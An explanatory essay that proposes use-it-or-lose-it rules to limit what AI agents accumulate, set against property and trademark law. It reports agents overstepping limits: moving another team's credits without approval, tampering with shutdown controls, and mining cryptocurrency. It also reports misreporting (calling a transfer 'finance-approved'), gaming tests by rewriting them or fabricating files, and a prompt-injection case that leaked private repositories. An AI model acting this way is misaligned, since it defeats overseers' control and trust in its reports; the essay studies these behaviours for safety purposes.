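# Use-it-or-lose-it rules as limits on resource accumulation by AI agents

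## What is a use-it-or-lose-it rule, and why consider one for AI agents?

A use-it-or-lose-it rule, or use rule for short, lets a holder keep a right only while using the thing held. The aircraft maker Fairchild lost some trade secrets in the design of a plane, the F45, this way. In 2011 a US federal court held that Fairchild no longer had any right in the secrets, because it had stopped building the F45 and was making no other commercial use of the design. The court did not examine whether Fairchild had meant to give the secrets up. According to *How IP Ends*, a survey by Fagundes and Perzanowski published in the New York University Law Review in April 2026, the judge reasoned that the information no longer had independent economic value for the firm and so was no longer a trade secret.

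Most property comes with no duty to use it. Someone who owns a field can leave it bare for decades and still own it, so long as nobody else moves in. In *Property Law for the Anthropocene Era*, Sprankling traces this default to English land law, which developed over centuries when the landscape hardly changed. Sprankling also sets out the economic defence made by Richard Posner and others, that permanent, secure title gives owners a reason to invest, and that owners who can sell freely will sell to whoever can make the most of the land. If that is right, a duty to use land adds little, because an owner who leaves it idle already gives up the price a more productive user would pay.

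Many legal systems impose some duty to use trademarks, patents, radio licences, water rights and land. One reason is that a holder may gain more by keeping something from others than by selling it. Fagundes and Perzanowski imagine a fossil fuel company that discovers a far more efficient refining method and shelves it for fear of selling less fuel. The secret is valuable to the company only while nobody uses it, so no ordinary buyer will persuade the company to sell it.

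### The five parts of a use rule

Every use rule must specify five things: which holdings it covers, what counts as use (the use test), how long disuse may last (the clock), who may trigger the loss, and what happens to the right afterwards. A holding is anything that a person, company or AI agent can keep others from using. It is idle when its holder keeps it without using it for its purpose. Fagundes and Perzanowski propose use rules for US patents and copyrights, neither of which now depends on use. Their two proposals specify these five things quite differently.

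| Part | Proposed rule for patents | Proposed rule for copyrights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding | A granted patent | Copyright in a work |
| Use test | Selling products or services that embody the invention, using it in-house, or licensing it to a firm that does one of these | Distributing, displaying or performing the work in public, or doing so with a work derived from it |
| Clock | Five years to first use, then three years from the day use stops | Fourteen years to first use, then fourteen from a lapse (an illustration, not a firm figure) |
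| Trigger | A challenge in court; a statement of use on file counts in the holder's favour | A challenge in court |
| Afterwards | Anyone may use the invention | Rights that the author had signed away return to the author, whose own clock then starts; if the author makes no use either, anyone may use the work |

The use test is the hardest part of the rule, because a holder who wants only to keep the right will make token use, meaning use for the sake of passing the test. Fagundes and Perzanowski have to rule out an e-book on sale for $10 million, a poem recited in a remote and inaccessible place, and a patent licence whose only purpose is to settle a lawsuit. Setting the time limit is also difficult, because a drug company needs longer than a software firm to bring an invention to market. Fagundes and Perzanowski therefore excuse reasonable delay, such as a wait for regulators or for a technology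 that does not yet exist, but each excuse can be disputed in court.

What should happen after an owner loses a right through non-use depends on the kind of property. Society loses nothing when anyone may use an invention or a story, but an office building without an owner decays and attracts vandals. So when Fagundes and Perzanowski consider the idea of a use rule for land, they have to provide for its resale, dedication to the public, or transfer to the state. A lapsed trademark usually goes to the next trader who adopts it.

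### Other ways to lose a right

Courts use the names for these losses loosely, but the differences matter. Abandonment requires the holder to stop using the thing and intend to give it up, as when Kingsford-Clorox announced in the Wall Street Journal that it was dropping the Duraflame mark. Forfeiture requires only that the holder fail to meet a condition, even by accident, as when a patent owner forgets to pay a maintenance fee. Expiry happens when a fixed term runs out, as the copyright on early Mickey Mouse cartoons did in 2024. An owner can also lose a right to a rival possessor. Under adverse possession, for example, a trespasser who occupies neglected land for long enough takes title to it, so the right survives but changes hands.

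Disuse alone is poor evidence of abandonment, since people leave books unread for years and still mean to keep them. Common-law courts therefore treated long disuse as only one sign of intent. In a 1943 trademark case between two publishers, the court found abandonment after weighing twenty years of non-use together with the holder's own written statements. A strict use rule removes the inquiry into intent. Fagundes and Perzanowski call this kind of loss "ex post invalidation", because a right that was once valid no longer meets a substantive requirement, and they keep "forfeiture" for missed fees and paperwork. They concede that many courts and scholars use "forfeiture" more widely. The wider sense, which includes loss for non-use, is more convenient for a subject that runs from trademarks to radio licences.

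A forfeiture rule would be easier to apply to AI agents than an abandonment rule, because it would require only a record of use. Under an abandonment rule, someone would have to establish what the agent, or the person behind it, intended.

### Locke on spoilage and money

The classic philosophical argument for tying ownership to use is in chapter 5 of John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke starts from a world that belongs to everyone in common, and argues that a person who gathers acorns makes them his own by the labour of gathering. But a person may take only as much as he can use before it spoils, and "Whatever is beyond this, is more than his share". Locke applies the same limit to land. If the grass inside a man's fence rots on the ground, or his fruit perishes unpicked, the land counts as waste despite the fence, and someone else may take it.

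This is already a use rule with all five parts. Its clock is unusual because nobody has to set it or watch it, since plums rot in a week on their own. As Locke says, hoarding them is foolish as well as dishonest.

Locke himself explains why the limit stops binding once people use money. A man who swaps plums that would have rotted in a week for nuts that will keep a year wrongs nobody, and neither does he if he then swaps the nuts for a piece of metal and keeps it all his life. He may hold any amount as long as nothing perishes uselessly. Once people agree to accept gold and silver in exchange for perishable goods, he can farm more land than his household needs for food, sell the surplus, and store the proceeds indefinitely without breaking the rule. Locke imagines an island of a hundred families, cut off from all trade, with enough land for a hundred thousand times as many and nothing that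 could serve as money. Nobody there has any reason to fence in more land than his family can use. If the islanders found something durable and scarce that their neighbours valued, they would begin to enlarge their holdings at once.

Locke does not think this unjust. He argues that people who consented to the use of money also consented to "disproportionate and unequal Possession of the Earth", and that under governments the laws settle who owns what. The spoilage limit still holds, but it hardly constrains anyone. A modern legislature that wants to limit idle holdings has to set a time limit by statute, because decay no longer sets one.

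A use-it-or-lose-it rule also has to define use, and Locke's text shows how a narrow definition can go wrong. He classed great tracts of America as waste, still open to takers, because he thought the people living there had more land than they did or could use. He measured use largely as a farmer would, and someone who hunted on the same land would have measured it differently.

### What an AI agent can hold

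An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, accounts or other software. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In practice, agents hold things regardless of who legally owns them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AI systems own property outright.

Computing power is the most basic resource for an AI agent, which cannot run without it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for agents, compares computing power to food for humans. An agent may have a quota of processor time that its principal pays for, or it may buy its own.

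An agent can also hold credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that give it more permissions than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one repository, a shared store of code on GitHub. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with the older, broad kind of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Nearly all of that authority goes unused. This also happens outside AI. The paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they had.

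Agents also hold money, usually as a spending limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how delegation can cause such a limit to be exceeded. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the principal may end up with two items. Some agents have their own funds. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 on a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together). Its agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successor agents. Running copies therefore also count as holdings, and each copy can have holdings of its own.

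Data is the hardest of these resources to take back. An administrator can revoke an agent's access to a database, but that doesn't remove the copies the agent has already made. Domain names are a simpler case. Registrars originally gave them to whoever asked first. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes how speculators bought names that matched well-known trademarks and offered them for sale at high prices. An agent with an account and a means of payment could do the same.

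Almost none of the resources an AI agent might accumulate spoil in Locke's sense. An unused hour of processor time is lost, like a plum that rots, but the quota that provides the next hour remains. Money and data keep indefinitely, and a credential lasts until it expires or someone revokes it.

### Why consider a use rule for agents

The underlying worry is instrumental resource acquisition, which means gathering resources because they help with almost any goal, not because anyone values them for themselves. An agent that books travel and an agent that proves theorems have different purposes, but both would do better with more computing power, more money and wider permissions. *How to Count AIs* adds that legal rights are also resources, since a licence or permit lets its holder do things that others can't. A large reserve increases the harm an agent could do if its goals turn out to be wrong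 or someone hijacks it. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading and publishing its user's private repositories, which the agent could access but did not need for its task. Whether agents seek surplus resources on their own is a separate empirical question, though Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which several models often picked a more powerful tool than the job required.

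The standard remedy is to grant agents less at the start. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises developers to restrict each permission to the minimum that a task needs. But somebody has to estimate that minimum in advance, and people tend to grant permissions freely. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Human review of each step will get harder if agents come to trade with one another too fast for direct oversight, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect in *Virtual Agent Economies*.

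Expiry dates help somewhat, but a token may expire before its task is finished or remain valid afterward, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that access last only while an agent maintains certain measures of trust. Neither approach depends on whether the agent uses the access it has. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works relevant to agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority and that almost none offered a way for permissions to lapse over time.

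Legal scholarship on how rights end suggests why a later check might work better than one made when permissions are granted. Fagundes and Perzanowski argue that a patent's value has to be guessed when it is granted, but a reviewer years later can look at what became of it. An agent's permissions seem similar. Nobody knows at the start which tools the work will require, but a month later a reviewer can check the logs to see which ones were used.

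Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies these legal doctrines to the holdings of AI agents as a group, so applying them this way is speculative. The nearest legal work is Fagan's, which applies the rules on abandoned property to AI systems that have lost their owners. Under this approach, whoever first gained decrypted access to such a system on a cloud server and took custody of it would generally own it. Fagan's work therefore treats the AI as property, while a use-it-or-lose-it rule for AI agents would treat it as the holder of property.

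The closest technical work to a use-it-or-lose-it rule for AI agents is a scheme by Parkinson and colleagues. Their agent starts with a small baseline of authority and borrows more on a lease, which draws down a budget by the minute. The budget refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget its unused authority is consuming and can hand that authority back. The extra authority expires with the lease whether or not the agent has used it, so disuse doesn't cause the loss and only means that the agent drew on its budget for nothing. The scheme has not been built, and Parkinson and colleagues call its performance an open question. One doubt about it also arose more than a decade ago, when the designers of a similar budget for human employees wondered whether people would use up whatever they had left just before each period ended to avoid losing it.

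## Do AI agents acquire more than their tasks need?

An AI agent can end up with too much by taking more than its task needs, by keeping something after the need has passed, or by breaking a rule to get something the task does need, such as another team's budget when its own runs out. These problems have different remedies. A use-it-or-lose-it rule directly addresses only the second, because an agent loses a resource only after leaving it idle for a while. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured the first and third problems and found both to be uncommon. Neither measured whether agents keep what they no longer need, so the argument on that point still rests mostly on theory.

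### Why more resources help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care, because it will tend to develop certain drives, including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012) stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help achieve nearly any final goal. Sceptics reply that this projects human ambition onto machines.

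Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. In a simplified version of their example, the only important choice is whether to shut down, which leaves the agent in state A permanently, or to keep running and settle in either B or C on the next move. Suppose that the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, that nobody knows which state has which reward, and that only the final state matters.

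| Reward in A (shut down) | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep running |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep running |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep running |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep running |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Running is best in four of the six arrangements because it leads to two places and shutting down leads to only one, not because the rewards themselves favour it.

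The theorem generalises this count to any set of rewards, shuffled among the states in every possible way. Suppose one action leads to a range of futures that contains a copy of everything a second action leads to, and the two ranges don't overlap. Then at least as many shuffles make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Since shutdown is usually a dead end, most reward functions in many environments also favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

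Turner and colleagues also give power a numerical definition, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count. V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2 and a state with two places to settle scores 2/3. With n places the score is n/(n + 1), so a third place raises it to 3/4 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. In this setting, more options always help on average, but each additional one soon adds very little, which matters if acquiring them takes time or resources.

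None of this proves that agents hoard. The theorem concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues raise resource accumulation only at the end, as a conjecture about agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal and covers any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, but it too is about options in general rather than resource accumulation in particular.

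An older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does treat resources directly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides a universe into regions, and an agent can move resources among them. The agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would achieve more for it elsewhere. It keeps unspent resources for the next step, much as Locke's farmers could keep gold.

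### From "power would help" to "the agent will seek it"

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses ordinary decision trees to model an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's preferences are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In Tarsney's simplest definition of power, one position gives more power than another if it leaves the agent all the same prospects and some further ones. An agent with random preferences is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but it isn't certain to, because the extra prospects may be worth nothing to it.

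The same reasoning extends to a login that an agent has finished with, though Tarsney does not discuss that case. An agent that keeps the login can do everything it could do without it, and more. If there is no penalty for keeping it, a randomly chosen agent will more often keep it than hand it back. But an agent whose goals never require the login again gains nothing by keeping it and may do so only by chance. Even a tiny penalty would make handing it back the better choice for that agent.

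Real choices seldom have this form, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other nine equally prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the one it dreads. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Neither position is simply "more powerful", and nobody can predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

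The prediction becomes strong again where near-absolute power is within reach. An agent with such power could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, which is useful whatever it wants, so most agents would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney contrasts this with a crowded world like the present one, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power and pursuing power is risky. Instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in that world, which is where an agent with a cloud quota and a company credit card operates. Keeping a free login is perhaps the exception, since it comes closer than most choices to Tarsney's idealised case of gaining options without giving anything up.

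Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap earlier in the argument, between two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many different goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals need not give up all the others to gain resources for one.

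Thorstad also doubts that counting shuffled rewards reveals much about the agents people actually build. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the crimes. That doesn't mean the person came close to becoming a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning made those arrangements unlikely. Thorstad expects training to do something similar for AI. He also questions counting itself, with an example in which the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep for ever. The theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If that seems silly because all the sheep-counting states amount to the same thing, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent would choose.

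These objections succeed against the claim Thorstad is attacking, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A use rule doesn't depend on a claim that strong. A company has reason to recover idle processor quota even from an agent that would never seek such power. The company needs to know whether agents take or keep moderate surpluses in ordinary work, and neither the theorem nor its critics can settle that. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* shows how much depends on the assumptions. It too starts from randomly chosen desires, and finds a bias towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. Thorstad reads the results as also supporting a preference for open options, but not a general pursuit of power.

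### Shortcuts when the proper route fails

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like jobs at a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, a software team is short of cloud credits and its services will soon slow down for customers. The agent may scale services down, request an extension and record the decision. It also has a tool that can move credits out of another team's account, though in the ordinary version this requires approval from the finance department. In the quota task, the agent has to submit a training job for graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline. It has an assigned account and may ask for more quota or higher priority. The shortcut is to submit the job through another account with greater privileges.

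The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The prompt never pointed out the shortcut, so the agent had to find it in the files and tools. Models used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Not all 86 were violations, because two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut. The counts below for versions A and H come from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, and the rest follow from the total and the differences they report.

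| Version | Conditions | Runs with the shortcut, of 210 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Policy forbids the shortcut; the official route works | 4 |
| B | As A, with monitoring | 6 |
| C | As A, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| D | As A, with critical stakes | 4 |
| E | As D, with the stakes framed as existential | 3 |
| F | As A, but the policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| G | As F, but the shortcut does not help with the task | 1 |
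| H | As A, but the official route cannot succeed | 37 |

Necessity had by far the largest effect on whether models took shortcuts. When the researchers blocked the official route, shortcut use rose from 4 runs to 37. Raising the stakes had no effect. With the official route open, models broke a clear prohibition in only 17 of 840 runs, about 2%.

The comparison of F with G is better evidence about hoarding, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. The agent was free to take the shortcut in both versions, but models took it 17 times when it helped and only once when it didn't. An agent that gathered resources for use beyond its present task would have had some reason to take the shortcut in version G. The test is an imperfect measure of hoarding because only some of the shortcuts involve a resource that an agent could store, and none of the runs lasted long enough for a reserve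 to become useful. Still, it suggests that the models mostly took things because their task called for it.

The logs support that reading. An AI-assisted review confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first. In one blocked version of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 scaled services down, found itself 500 credits short, and moved exactly 500 credits from the other team, noting that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5, with the same shortfall, reported that it needed approval and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke the rule, but it took no more than the task required. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would have had nothing to reclaim, because GLM-5.1 took the credits for the task and used them on it right away.

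Knowing right from wrong in principle was not enough to prevent this. Thorstad supports his optimism about training with an exchange in which GPT-4o refused, for sound moral reasons, to infect people with tumours in order to cure cancer faster. But in 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, the model had opened the relevant policy or another document that marked the boundary before crossing it, though opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it. Some models also misdescribed what they had done. One called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", which is a reason for caution about relying on an agent's own account of how it uses its holdings.

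Rates varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 cases, with rates of about 17% each. The other eight models had a combined rate of 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never used a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases: the budget task, one about deploying software, and one about a computer due for decommissioning. The other four, including the GPU quota task, accounted for 13.

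In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked version on those three tasks with the two Gemini models, which used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles, stating the policy more clearly in the prompt, and giving them a formal way to record that the job was stuck. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. For this kind of rule-breaking, a legitimate way to stop or ask for more therefore looks like a better remedy than taking back idle holdings.

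### Taking more than the job requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closer to measuring surplus. The researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and defined the minimum resources and permissions each task required. An agent passed if it gained extra privileges for a legitimate reason, but failed if it went beyond the minimum, for example by giving itself unlimited administrator access while creating an account for someone else. Each run chained ten tasks into one long session, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 in all. The conditions varied whether the agent faced termination for a low success rate and whether it was told in the prompt that someone would review its work for shortcuts.

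An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of them. After correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54%. The Gemini 2.5 Pro rate may overstate power-seeking, because the model often finished a task and started the next one in the queue unasked, guessing at the instructions from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy. When they explicitly told the same model to acquire more privileges and persist, the judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that the test can detect the behaviour when it occurs.

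The category that includes resource hoarding had an average raw score of 0.87% across models, and GPT-5 mini, at 3.7%, contributed more than half of it. The category also covers scanning the network and collecting unnecessary data, and Azarm and colleagues give no separate figure for hoarding. The overall rate may also be too low, because they told the judge to ignore unneeded use of administrator privileges wherever such use is standard practice. An organisation might want to reclaim those surplus permissions.

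Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks. It appeared in 8.7% of tasks that took models 16 to 20 turns, against 1.0% of those finished within five. But the overall correlation was weak, and within individual models it was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini's result may again reflect hallucination. Whether the trend would continue over days or weeks of work is an open question. It matters because a reserve is more useful to an agent that expects to go on working.

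Cheating on the tests was a more frequent problem for some models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini had raw scores of 8.4% and 8.9% for specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. After failing at the task itself, they deleted or rewrote tests, or fabricated the files the tests checked for. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up early, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks. These cases are one reason to expect agents to game a use test too.

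Neither benchmark includes the strongest models in use by December 2026, and both used short tasks. *Instrumental Choices* gave each agent half an hour. Newer models could do better or worse. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both among the more capable models in *Instrumental Choices*, were at opposite extremes of its results.

There is less evidence from outside such benchmarks. ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reportedly mined cryptocurrency without authorisation. If so, it diverted computing power to something no task required, a clearer case than either benchmark recorded. One incident can't show how common the behaviour is. A rule against leaving resources idle wouldn't have caught it, because mining keeps processors busy.

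### Keeping what is no longer needed

Two of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* come close to testing whether agents keep resources they no longer need. In one, a computer is about to go out of service, and the agent can tamper with the shutdown controls to keep it available. This was among the three tasks with the most shortcuts. But the agent still needed the computer to submit its analysis, and the scoring also counted forged submissions, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent gives up resources it has finished using. In the other task, an agent answering support tickets can leave hidden notes for its future sessions instead of using the approved handover. Those notes would remain after the job ended, but this was one of the four tasks that together produced only 13 cases.

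*SysAdmin* provides less direct evidence. Partway through a session, the researchers sent the agent a security alert telling it to abandon its work, with a code that the agent had seen in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, often demanding better proof of authority. Being suspicious of an unexpected message is different from trying to keep a resource, and in some settings a careful operator would want that suspicion. But the refusals do suggest that a use rule should not depend on the agent's agreement, and it doesn't have to if an administrator can cancel a quota or a login directly.

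A proper test of whether agents keep resources they no longer need would be simple to build. The tester would give an agent a large quota or a powerful login for the first stage of a long job, provide an easy way to return it, and check what the agent still holds after that stage ends. Varying the charge for holding resources would show whether agents keep them for a purpose or merely fail to return them. Tarsney's result suggests that this distinction matters, because a small charge should be enough to make an agent return a resource it has no further use for, while an agent building a reserve would pay the charge.

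Agents can end up with idle resources without seeking them, so organisations have reason to worry about them even before knowing whether agents seek more than their tasks need. The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe did nothing to acquire its surplus tools, which came with its user's login. Even models that almost never take extra resources can accumulate many unused permissions if people keep granting them and nobody revokes them.

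## How do owners lose trademarks they do not use?

Trademark registers also accumulate unused rights that nobody removes. A trademark is a word, symbol or design that distinguishes one trader's goods or services from another's. The US register held about 3 million registrations at the end of 2022, and more than a million may have covered at least one product or service that the owner was not selling under the mark. That estimate comes from *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

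Trademark rights depend on use because a trademark is supposed to show buyers where a product comes from, and a name that appears on nothing for sale can't do that. In 1918 the US Supreme Court held that the right to a mark "grows out of its use, not its mere adoption", so a trader doesn't own a name just by thinking of it.

Unused trademarks do harm mainly because the names firms want are scarce. In *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Johnson & Johnson Inc.* (1980), Judge Leval observed that distinctive names are almost unlimited, but that big consumer firms preferred ordinary words that praise the product, such as Sure and Rely. Few such words exist. The EU General Court held in *Hasbro v EUIPO* (2021) that an unused mark narrows the choice of names left to competitors and can obstruct competition.

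### The American rule

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1127, an owner abandons a trademark by ceasing to use it with intent not to resume. Courts may infer that intent from the circumstances. The challenger has the initial burden of proof, but three consecutive years of non-use are prima facie evidence of abandonment, meaning they are enough to prove it unless the owner rebuts them. The period was two years until Congress lengthened it in 1994.

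The rule still depends on the owner's intent, so it is an abandonment rule, but the presumption makes it work more like forfeiture. An owner who can't explain three years of nonuse is likely to lose the mark, whatever they privately intended.

An owner cannot defeat this presumption just by making one small sale every couple of years, because the statute defines use as "bona fide use" in the ordinary course of trade, "not made merely to reserve a right in a mark". Congress added those words in 1988, after courts had already refused to count such sales by Procter & Gamble and Exxon as use.

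### Procter & Gamble's minor brands

Procter & Gamble (P&G) acquired the name Sure in 1964 for a deodorant, which became one of the country's best-selling antiperspirants. It also applied that year to register Sure for tampons, and in 1970 it bought the name Assure, which a previous owner had registered for mouthwash and shampoo. P&G never launched the tampon, mouthwash or shampoo under these names, and kept the names for those products in what it called its "minor brands program".

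As Leval describes the programme, P&G's lawyers drew up a yearly list of every mark the company owned. They classed marks on everyday products as major brands, marks of no commercial interest as having no value, and all others as minor brands. For each minor brand, an employee had labels printed, stuck them on some other P&G product, and sent a small batch to ordinary customers. The lawyers called for 50 units a year, spread over at least ten states. Each case cost $2, whatever the product.

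P&G shipped Prell shampoo under 13 minor brand names and Scope mouthwash under 7. It had no tampon of its own until 1974, so it bought and repackaged other companies' tampons. In the 1960s these included Modess, made by a subsidiary of its rival Johnson & Johnson (J&J). P&G later repackaged Tampax, and kept doing so after launching its own tampon, Rely, apparently through an oversight. The minor brands did not appear in any catalogue or price list, and nobody checked whether shops sold the goods. Hardly anyone at P&G knew the brands existed.

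J&J's subsidiary wanted to call its new tampon Assure. Searches of the register in 1974 and 1976 found P&G's registrations, and J&J's trademark lawyer advised both times that the name appeared unavailable. He then hired an investigator and had the sales force look in shops for the products the registrations covered. The sales force found none, and the investigator reported that P&G's marketing staff had never heard of them. J&J put its tampon on test sale in October 1978, and P&G sued in November.

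The sales figures at trial were tiny, totaling $1,527.50 for the three products. Sure tampons had brought in $874.70 over nearly twelve years, at about 50 cases a year. Assure shampoo had brought in $491.30 since 1970, and Assure mouthwash $161.50 in the three years P&G had shipped it.

Leval held that P&G had no enforceable right in any of the three marks. He relied on an earlier appeal over a perfume called Snob, whose US owner had made 89 sales in 20 years, mainly to keep out a French competitor. The court in that case reasoned that if a maintenance programme alone could justify minimal sales, the requirement of good-faith commercial use would disappear. P&G's shipments were regular, but Leval found them nominal and not a real attempt to build a trade.

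P&G argued that the programme was commercially necessary because choosing and registering a name takes so long that a finished product might have to wait for one. Leval accepted that this could justify part of the programme. A company might keep a name alive artificially if it had reasonably firm plans to use it on a particular product and did not take unreasonably long to do so. But P&G had 127 minor names, enough for about 50 years of launches at its recent rate. Its witnesses swore that it had a present intention to use each of 13 shampoo names, although it sold only three shampoos and had introduced one in the past decade. It had also launched a tampon and tested a new mouthwash and a new shampoo without choosing any of the disputed names.

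P&G also pointed to its sworn affidavit of continued use. The affidavit had made its registration of Sure for tampons "incontestable", meaning that only abandonment or fraud could undo it. Leval replied that it would be odd if long non-use and an inaccurate affidavit could give P&G a right it had never gained through use. He ordered the Assure registrations cancelled, and an appeals court affirmed.

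Leval did not find that P&G had sued in bad faith. J&J's subsidiary had also made a few token sales, in January 1977, under the Assure name to qualify for registration. The 1988 reform removed much of the need for such sales by letting a firm apply if it genuinely intends to use a mark, though it must still start using the mark before registration.

### Exxon and the Humble name

Unlike P&G's names, which had never meant anything to buyers, Humble was famous. By 1972 the Humble Oil & Refining Company had put up more than 20,000 Humble signs at its service stations. It then decided that trading as Humble, Esso and Enco confused customers, and on 1 January 1973 it became Exxon. Its board had already resolved to keep using Humble "in ways other than as a primary brand name".

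Writing for a federal appeals court in *Exxon Corporation v. Humble Exploration Company Inc*, Higginbotham (1983) described how Exxon tried to keep its rights to the name Humble. Exxon sold a few packaged products labeled with both Exxon and Humble to selected customers. These sales came to $9.28 in 1973, nothing in 1974, $140.12 in 1975 and $42.05 in 1976. It also set up three "name protection companies", which sold $395,814 of Exxon fuel in bulk over seven years with the word Humble on the invoices. In 1974, a Texas businessman named his new company Humble Exploration because he believed that Exxon had abandoned the name. Exxon sued in 1977.

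The trial judge sided with Exxon. He distinguished the P&G case because Humble still had enormous goodwill among the public, so he considered using the name to protect the mark a good-faith use. The appeals court disagreed because Exxon had told the selected customers that they were getting ordinary Exxon products, so nobody relied on the word Humble to know whose fuel it was. The court called the mark's role in these sales "fictional" and held that the sales did not count as use, despite their value.

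Higginbotham added that a sale can pass the test even if the seller's private motive is to keep the mark, provided that buyers rely on the mark to identify the product.

Exxon could still keep the Humble name if it intended to resume using it. The trial judge had found only that Exxon intended to keep the name. Higginbotham pointed out that an owner may want to keep a mark forever without planning to use it, and that owners could hoard marks if that wish were enough. An intention to resume requires plans for commercial use. He contrasted Exxon with the owner of a beer trademark that had survived eight years of non-use, partly because the owner had maintained the brewery so that it could restart production fairly quickly.

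The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Exxon had such plans, and let him choose whether to hear more evidence. It did not rule that Exxon had lost the name, or decide whether Exxon could block confusing uses of Humble under common law.

### Five years in the European Union

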